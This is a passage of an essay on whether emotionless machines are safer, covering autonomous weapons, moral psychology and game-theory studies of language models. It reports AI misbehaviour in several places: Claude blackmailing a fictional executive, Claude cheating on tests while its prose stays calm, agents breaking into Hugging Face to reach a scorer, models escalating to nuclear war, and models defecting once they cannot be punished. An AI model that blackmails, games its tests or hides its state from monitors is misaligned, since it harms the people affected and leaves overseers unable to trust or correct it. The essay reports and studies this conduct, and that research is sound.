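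In the military, however, this anger often doesn't get wrongdoers reported. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines in the survey said they would report a member of their own unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Arkin's recording robot could report the offender without indignation, just as a speed camera does. Resentment therefore seems the easiest of these emotions to replace, at least where written rules define what counts as a wrong and people will act on the report.

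### Compassion and the power to refuse

While American soldiers were killing people at My Lai, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between them and a group of fleeing villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and then had the villagers flown out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that replacing soldiers with robots would remove people like Thompson, because a robot would have no compassion to stop it from killing civilians. It calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone builds them.

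One of its examples is about understanding rather than mercy. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting. A soldier can share enough of the mother's fear to see that nobody there is a threat, while a robot might detect two armed people and a third running at it. Better software might solve this recognition problem without empathy. Thompson's case is different because both he and the men who were shooting could see exactly what was happening.

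Compassion can also protect people whom the law doesn't. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. A man in that state seemed to him too much like a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, so a robot that obeyed every rule of war would have been allowed to kill him, and would have done so if its objective was to hit lawful targets.

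*Losing Humanity* also warns that robots would suit dictators, because human troops may refuse to fire on a crowd. In August 1991, a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, which thousands of civilians had surrounded, and the coup it was supposed to support soon collapsed. Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders too, but a dictator who controls the software could remove that ability from every robot at once.

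Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, granted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that armed robots would not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear. He also thought they would not torture anyone unless somebody programmed them to. But he argued that decisions about life and death may need compassion and intuition, which people might have and robots do not. He asked governments to halt work on the weapons while they agreed on rules.

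Heyns's "might" matters because compassion does not always restrain soldiers. Most of the Americans at My Lai had the same capacity for compassion as Thompson, yet they joined in or stood by. The experiments on dehumanisation suggested that people can stop thinking of a victim as having a mind when they stand to gain from harming him. A fair comparison would therefore set a robot's likely mistakes against how often soldiers hold back, which nobody has measured.

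Other objections would apply even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. According to a summary in Ethik und Militär (2014), Arkin himself lists the danger that governments will go to war more readily when they have fewer soldiers to lose. *Robots and Respect* considers whether such weapons are evil in themselves, whatever their results. It concludes that the philosophical basis for this objection is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

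### The Geneva talks in 2026

In 2012, Elektor's *Does the World Want Lethal Autonomous Robots?* said the technology was at least 20 or 30 years away. By November 2026, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, was citing growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying such weapons. These reports are often hard to check because the public record doesn't always show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

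Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The group and its partners wanted the treaty's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol.

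The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

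The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, ban those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Neither ban depends on whether a robot without emotions would be more or less humane than a soldier.

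### When a rule against harm conflicts with a larger benefit

We can learn more about compassion from people who have lost much of theirs. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people with the same kind of brain damage as Damasio's patients. They had very little empathy, guilt or embarrassment, but their intelligence was mostly normal. Earlier studies had found that such patients still know society's moral rules. The researchers compared the six with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

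Everyone considered 50 imaginary situations. Some had an obviously wrong option, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all six patients rejected it, as the others did. The patients also answered normally when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one.

The difference appeared in 13 situations where a person had to harm somebody directly for a greater good, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The patients were more willing to do this in all 13, and their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, if 40 per cent of healthy people approved of an act, about 76 per cent of the patients would.

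This supports Arkin in simple cases. People with hardly any compassion still gave the right answer when they knew a clear rule and nothing weighed against it. But in war there are often strong reasons to break the rule. A machine that only counted lives might kill a child to save a platoon, and people disagree about what is right in such cases. Some philosophers would say the patients judged better than the healthy volunteers, because the patients chose to save more people.

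Other studies connect emotion with refusing to do direct harm. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies in which people with damage or disease in the front of the brain more often accepted such harm for a greater good. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain central to memory, refused more often than healthy people to harm one person for the sake of many. These patients also showed stronger emotional arousal than healthy people.

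Koenigs and colleagues also note that patients like theirs are unusually quick to anger. In an earlier experiment with real money, such patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did, even though rejecting an offer left them with nothing. Their injuries had removed their guilt but not their temper. Emotions don't necessarily disappear together, and a mind that has lost only the restraining ones may be worse than a mind with none. The same could happen to a language model in training. Claude blackmailed people more often when researchers weakened only its "nervous" pattern.

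### Harm at the press of a button

What people say about smothering a baby may differ from what they would do. To get closer to behaviour, Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder*, asked volunteers to carry out pretend violence on a research assistant. The volunteers hit his shin with a hammer, with a pipe under his trouser leg to protect him. They also brought a rock down on a rubber hand, fired a replica pistol in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and, finally, smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Each time, the experimenter told them that nobody would be hurt. A second group watched somebody else do these things, and a third made similar but harmless movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf.

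The researchers measured how far the volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of stress. Just before each act, this narrowing had increased by an average of 75 units in the people about to perform the pretend violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to do something harmless. Since performers and watchers both knew nobody would suffer, concern for the victim can't easily explain the gap between them. Cushman and colleagues think people also have an aversion to the act itself, perhaps because they learned early in life that hitting makes others cry.

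The connection with moral judgement was modest. Among 51 people in a separate study, those whose vessels narrowed more under stress found it less acceptable to throw someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest (a correlation of −0.31). But when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether it was acceptable, they found no connection. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a study of dementia patients, found that those with less aversion to harming others also had less empathic concern. Their aversion was unrelated to how well they could plan and control their thinking.

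Cushman and colleagues conclude that pressing a button to release a bomb may not set off the aversion, even though the person pressing it knows what will happen, because the action is nothing like hitting someone. People have long killed from a distance, and bomber crews in the Second World War burned whole cities. Using a machine to replace a gunner who fires at coordinates would remove less restraint than using one to replace a soldier who searches houses and sees the people inside.

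We also don't know how much restraint soldiers show at close range, and so how much could be lost. Cushman and colleagues repeat the claim that soldiers at the front often miss on purpose. The claim comes largely from S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian who said that most infantrymen in the Second World War never fired their weapons. Later historians have doubted that he had the evidence.

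### Fear, and a simulated nuclear war

Fear protects the person who feels it. A woman whom researchers call S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, to a rare disease. She can pick up snakes without fear, although she says she hates them. She has also walked into a series of dangerous situations, and people have threatened her with a knife and with a gun. This was partly because her neighbourhood was violent, but she also seems to have been poor at noticing and avoiding danger.

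Arkin welcomes machines without fear because frightened soldiers can kill bystanders, but fear among leaders may have saved a great many lives. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) mentions the intense fear that John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev felt in 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, wanted to see how language models would behave in a similar crisis.

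He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to mimic an accident or a misunderstood order.

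At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games, and in 76 per cent the crisis escalated to threats against the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an action just short of all-out war, and the accident rule raised it to that level. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The opponent backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats.

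Payne gives two possible reasons why the models used nuclear weapons so readily. The models may lack the horror that restrains people. Or we may overestimate how restrained people are, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and we can study only the crises that ended without their use.

The results for GPT-5.2 show that a lack of fear can't be the whole explanation. When a game had no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons, and in a game against itself both sides held back for 40 turns. When defeat would come at a fixed time, it used them in every game. Yet it presumably had no more fear in the games without a deadline. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint in training, where people rewarded it for avoiding aggression, and that a deadline could overcome this. So a model can show restraint without fear, but that restraint may give way under pressure that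 a person's fear of nuclear war might withstand.

GPT-5.2's restraint also put it at a disadvantage in games without a deadline. It lost all four to the other models, which learned to escalate because doing so carried little risk. It won six of its eight games with a deadline.

These were games with made-up countries, and the scenarios encouraged boldness. Some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. No human players took part for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. The results matter more for officials who might ask a language model for advice than for decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which nobody is proposing to leave to one.

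In principle, a calculation can deter an attack as fear does, provided it treats destruction as much worse than defeat. Suppose a leader who will otherwise lose can launch an attack with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 70 per cent chance of destroying both countries. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. If destruction also counts as 0, attacking is worth 0.3 and the leader attacks. If destruction counts as −10, attacking is worth 0.3 − 7 = −6.7, and the leader accepts defeat. Terrified people already treat destruction as much worse than defeat, but a machine's designer has to include the −10, and may forget to in a game where only winning matters.

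### Remorse as a counter

Remorse comes after the harm is done, but it can make people more likely to help someone else. In a 1972 field experiment, Dennis Regan and colleagues had a man ask shoppers to take his picture and then pretend that the camera had broken. Some shoppers believed they had broken it. A little later, each shopper passed a woman whose groceries were falling out of a torn bag. Of those who believed they had broken the camera, 55 per cent told her about the bag, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

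Guilt usually puts a person at a disadvantage, and shameless people can easily exploit someone who feels it. So it isn't obvious how guilt could last in a population where the most successful behaviour spreads. In 2017 the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues studied this in simulations where agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. An agent's guilt was a counter that went up each time the agent let its partner down. When the counter reached a threshold, the agent had to make amends, which left it worse off.

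In a small example of this finding, two agents meet for ten rounds. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2, and both agents refuse to help in the first round. An agent that feels guilt then gives up 1 point to make amends and helps in all nine remaining rounds. If its partner also feels guilt, each ends with 9 − 1 = 8 points. If its partner never feels guilt, it ends with −10 and the partner with 18. Two agents that never feel guilt both end with 0. An agent therefore scores higher without guilt whoever its partner is, so guilt dies out.

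An agent could instead make amends only if a partner who has also refused does the same. Two such agents still end with 8 each. But when one of them meets a shameless agent, it goes on refusing, and both end with 0. Shamelessness then has no advantage, and in the simulations this conditional guilt allowed cooperation to thrive. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) reduces an agent's payoff for working out how a partner feels and places the agents in networks, where they deal mostly with neighbours. Guilt survives more easily in networks because guilty agents form clusters and benefit from each other's help.

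These programs feel no guilt, but the counter does what guilt does in people, so a machine can have this restraint without the emotion. However, the counter works among agents that are roughly equal and will meet again. An agent with this counter would have little reason to make amends to a villager who can neither help nor harm it, unless its designers separately required it to.

Arkin has designed a similar system for armed robots, called an ethical adaptor. Before a strike, the robot estimates the damage it will do to civilians and their property. If the actual damage is worse than estimated, a number called guilt goes up. As guilt passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum it cannot fire at all. The number cannot fall during a mission, and only people can reset it, after reviewing what happened.

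A system that records guilt and takes away a robot's weapons is in one way better than human remorse, because the robot can't make excuses or get used to killing. But it depends entirely on what the robot detects. If the robot bombs a wedding and classifies the dead as fighters, it records no guilt and keeps its weapons. It may also count a strike as a success because it killed twenty civilians, exactly as predicted. A person might be haunted by those deaths for life and refuse to do it again, even though the estimate was right.

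### Giving machines care

Some people would rather give machines something like compassion than a list of rules. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. He doubts that people can keep control of systems much more intelligent than themselves. He knows of only one case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it, that of a mother and her baby. He argued that a machine with such instincts would not want to lose them, because it would not want us to die. He admitted that he did not know how to build such a machine.

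The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought this was the wrong framing. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to make their own choices, and a baby has little say in its own life. LeCun was more sympathetic. He said that machines should have built-in objectives, like the instincts of animals, that make them obey people and care about them.

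Li's objection seems right about the comparison, but it doesn't solve Hinton's problem. If a machine became too powerful to control, most people would want it to care about them. The bigger difficulty is that caring for someone can make an agent treat everyone else worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were considerate towards each other, and many mothers would push other children out of the way to save their own.

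An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues shows on a small scale how sincere compassion for one child can lead people to harm others they have never heard about. Volunteers heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and could move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those who had tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. A machine that made such decisions for a whole country would need impartial rules as well as sympathy, as a hospital does.

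### Less outrage at machines

A machine's lack of emotion also changes how people react to the harm it does, and their anger helps get harm corrected. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested this in eight studies of hiring, in which a company discriminated against women through either a human employee or an algorithm. People were less outraged when the algorithm was responsible, mainly because they didn't think it was prejudiced. The same was true of people who worked in technology.

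Dolan's experiments seem to show the opposite, since people paid to punish an unfair algorithm as often as an unfair human. But those participants had lost money themselves, whereas Bigman's were judging what had happened to somebody else. Victims may be just as angry at a machine as at a person, while other people care less. That would be a serious problem for victims who rely on public pressure, especially those who don't know they were harmed. The Black patients whom the hospital software ranked too low probably didn't know it.

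Bigman's participants were partly right. As Strawson would expect, they felt less indignation where they saw no ill will, and a hiring program probably has none. But they were wrong to hold the company less responsible when its algorithm had discriminated, and to be less likely to find it legally liable, because the company had chosen the program and the women had lost the same jobs.

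## Whether a machine without emotions is easier or harder to predict

To prevent harm by a machine, people need to predict what it will do. That could mean predicting its next action, the outcome it will eventually bring about, or its behaviour in conditions where nobody has seen it before. A machine that never loses its temper sounds easier to predict than a person who does, but the answer may differ for each of these.

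Someone who plays chess against a strong program can be almost certain of losing and still have little idea which piece it will move next. If she could predict every move, she could play as well as the program. With a wind-up toy, by contrast, we know exactly how its legs will move but not where it will end up on a cluttered floor.

We can predict that the program will win only because we know it plays to win. If its programmers had secretly made it protect its queen above all else, the queen would probably survive because the program is strong, but we wouldn't know to expect that. Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is even harder to predict, as with the key-collecting agent once keys became plentiful.

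### Putting ourselves in a machine's place

People mostly predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, without any theory. A woman who has to tell her brother that she has sold their late father's car imagines hearing the news herself, and expects him to be hurt because she would be. Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that human brains evolved to predict other humans this way because we can't work out what another brain will do cell by cell. The method works best on people who resemble us. Their example of its failure is old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators probably had no theory about why such an alien would want a woman. They imagined themselves as the alien but kept their own attraction to women.

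We can mispredict a machine by assuming it has feelings that it lacks, or by relying on such a feeling to stop it without noticing that we are. The second mistake seems more dangerous to me, because people don't think to forbid things they would never consider doing. For example, a man who tells an agent to cut his household spending may not think to add that it mustn't cancel his mother's nursing care, because anyone he might have hired would have been ashamed to do that.

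Language models are a mixed case because they learned from human writing. Anthropic compares a model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well. Someone who imagined being desperate could have guessed fairly well how Claude would behave in the blackmail experiment. But a model may resemble us in one situation and not in the next, and we can't tell which by imagining ourselves in its place.

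### Emotions as guarantees

In the late 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that emotions make people's threats and promises believable. In one of Frank's examples, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase. If he steals it, the owner can get it back by going to court, but that would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings for the day. A thief who knows that the owner acts only for financial gain can take the briefcase, because he knows the owner won't go to court. But if the thief can see that the owner would be angry enough to go to court at any cost, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to lose the earnings.

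Promises work similarly. A business partner will eventually have a chance to cheat undetected, and one who would feel wretched about cheating is safer than one who only calculates. This helps only if people can recognise such partners. Frank thought they often can, because it is hard to blush on purpose or to keep a frightened voice steady. If anyone could fake these signs, people would soon stop believing them.

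On this account, emotions make people harder to predict from their interests, but emotions also give signs of what people will do, which those who know them can read. An agent without emotions lacks these signs. Unless its designers have given it some other reason to keep promises, it will keep a promise to repay a loan only if repaying is in its interest when the loan is due.

Language models write emotional sentences easily, but these sentences are weaker evidence than a blush. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' apologies predict what the models do next. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Four models each played against a copy of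 themselves, in 8,640 games altogether. The researchers told each player how the previous round had gone, asked whether it wished to apologise, and then asked for its next move.

After defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated next in 73 per cent of the games where it apologised and 41 per cent of those where it didn't, so an apology was a sign that it was more likely to cooperate. Mistral Large 3 showed the reverse pattern after both players had defected, cooperating in 49 per cent of games if it apologised and 94 per cent if it didn't. In one set of 30 games between two copies of Mistral, where one had cooperated and the other had defected, both copies apologised and then defected every time.

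GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting against a cooperating partner. GPT-5.5 then cooperated in 96 per cent of games and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99 per cent. Their partners were copies of the same models, but cooperated in only 66 per cent of games with GPT-5.5 and 46 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ufeoshi and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that people judge an apology to be more sincere when the person apologising gives up more. So they let the models offer compensation by taking over some of their partner's penalty points. After only one player had defected, mutual cooperation followed compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not those from Claude and Mistral. This is a weak test of Frank's idea because the points had no effect on any later score. The models also chose when to apologise, so we can't tell from the results whether apologising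 changed what happened next. But the results suggest that someone dealing with an unknown model would not know whether to expect cooperation after it apologised.

The owner of a simple program can let others read it to check how it will behave, a guarantee people can't offer about themselves. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote complete strategies for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the researchers turned these into short programs. The models leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. An opponent could read such a program before the game and confirm that it would carry out its threats, even without anger to motivate it. Nobody can yet read a language model itself in this way.

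### Retaliation without resentment

Very simple programs can retaliate. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One player cooperates in the first round and from then on copies its partner's last move, except that it defects by accident in round 3. The final scores depend on how the partner responds:

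| Partner's rule | Points for the player that slipped | Points for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate again after a defection | 17 | 17 |
| Copy the other player's last move | 26 | 26 |
| Overlook the slip | 32 | 27 |

Each player has 6 points after two rounds, and the slip in round 3 puts the copying player ahead 11 to 6. In round 4 the copying player cooperates, because its partner did so in round 3, but an unforgiving partner now defects and draws level at 11. Both then defect for the last six rounds and finish with 17 points each. If the partner overlooks the slip, both players cooperate for the last seven rounds. The forgiving partner never recovers the points it lost in round 3, but it finishes with ten more than the unforgiving one. If both players copy each other, they take turns punishing each other after the slip until the game ends.

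The unforgiving player's rule contains no idea of what anybody owes it, though a spectator might say that the player bore a grudge. The player is also very easy to predict, since it always defects after round 3. The forgiving player's weakness is that a partner that expected forgiveness might slip on purpose. Its partner finished with 32 points and would have had only 30 without the slip.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 played much like the unforgiving rule. In their version, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner nothing. GPT-4 always cooperated with a program that always cooperated. When a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 still tended not to resume cooperating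 after a defection when the researchers renamed the options, changed the points to dollars or coins, or made the games longer.

GPT-4 started cooperating again once the researchers mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. People often forgive for the same reason, as Strawson's account of excuses predicts, so this doesn't distinguish resentment from calculation. Stronger evidence comes from a variation in which the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which gave it the most points. Resentment explains this badly, because GPT-4 defected in the first round, before it had seen its partner do anything.

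Refusing to forgive also raised GPT-4's score. It scored 90 against the program that defected once, and would have scored 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. The program otherwise cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, whereas the copying player in the ten-round example defected in return.

Other models play differently. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when their opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated.

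Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, in games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same points as the example above. For each model, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated immediately after its opponent had cooperated and immediately after its opponent had defected. Four of the models show how widely they varied:

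| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders. The label may be unfair, because some opponents were programs that always defect, and it makes sense to stop cooperating with those. Llama's results are the strangest, because it cooperated more with opponents that had just defected. Few people would have guessed this by imagining themselves in its place.

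Each game had a known length of ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, and never in the tenth. A partner who relied on those nine rounds would have been badly misled, but someone who assumed that Gemini was playing for points would have predicted the tenth correctly. The same assumption would have been wrong more often than not about Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. A machine's behaviour while people can still punish it may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do once they can't.

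### What repeated testing can tell us

Researchers can put identical copies of a model in the same situation a thousand times, none with any memory of the others, then change one word and start again. Affonso recorded 826,990 decisions. Nobody could collect this kind of evidence about a single person, since a bank, for example, can't offer a clerk the same bribe a thousand times to find out whether he would take it.

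Even a large number of tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases. The chance that 300 independent tests will all show no misbehaviour is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A company that gets this result can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. If customers use the model 100,000 times a day, a rate just under 1 per cent still means nearly 1,000 failures daily.

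The calculation also assumes that each copy acts separately, but the agents at OpenAI stopped doing so once they had a message board. It further assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in use. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far more often when it had concluded that the situation was real.

Test results may also go out of date when a company replaces a model. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, while the later GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. If a firm switched its negotiating agent to a newer model, the agent might negotiate very differently with the same instructions.

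Part of the drop at OpenAI may be due to model size, since Nano is very small and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the most advanced models, and did not test on a large scale whether a different cover story would change the results.

### Consistent aims or a hot mess

A machine may also be hard to predict because it doesn't pursue anything steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong aim or because they behave inconsistently. The answer matters for the argument from indifference, which assumes a system that keeps working towards an objective. They used a standard formula from statistics:

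error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the system's error that comes from variance.

A delivery drone that always lands 3 metres east of its target has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 0, so its incoherence is 0. A second drone lands 3 metres east half the time and 3 metres west the other half. Its average landing place is on target, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both drones miss by 3 metres every time, but customers can learn to predict the landing place of only the first.

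Hägele and colleagues adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini problems in science, programming and AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. The pattern remained when they compared long and short attempts at the same problem, which were about equally accurate, so it does not seem to arise only because harder problems take longer. When they asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

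Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

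Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, the argument from indifference is somewhat weaker, because a system that can't keep to an aim will have trouble holding on to power. It could still do serious harm, as the Therac-25 did without having any aim.

Their tasks had known right answers, and they believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could become the main kind of error as models improve. OpenAI's training had made this kind of mistake before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents there also show that scattered behaviour can serve a steady aim, since most of their actions accomplished nothing but nearly all the agents in METR's sample showed interest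 in the scorer.

Error-incoherence is also only the proportion of error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has 80 units of error from bias and 20 from variance, while its successor has 2 and 8. Incoherence has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, although the new model has less of both kinds of error.

Inconsistency is sometimes easy to reduce. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. This works for exam questions, but not for actions such as deleting a database, where a single attempt can do the harm.

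### Calm words and a desperate state

A model's tone can be a poor guide to its internal state, as Anthropic found with Claude on the impossible programming tasks. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, Claude's text contained clear warning signs. Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", asked whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated in capitals when the tests passed. But when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, it sometimes cheated while its prose stayed composed, and a supervisor who read only that text would have seen nothing wrong. Because the researchers added the desperation themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often a model reaches such a state on its own while sounding calm.

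Anthropic suggests measuring these patterns during a model's training and use, so that a sudden rise in desperation or panic would prompt a closer look at its output. The measurement would partly serve the same purpose as Frank's blush, because it would not depend on the model's text. However, only someone with access to the model's internals could take it, so a customer or another company's agent would still have only the text.

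Anthropic warns that training models to hide emotional expression might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the models to mask them. Even without masking, a monitor for emotion-like states might miss dangerous behavior, because nobody has shown that a model has to be in such a state before it does something dangerous. An agent that broke into a company simply because training had made it persistent might give the monitor nothing to detect.
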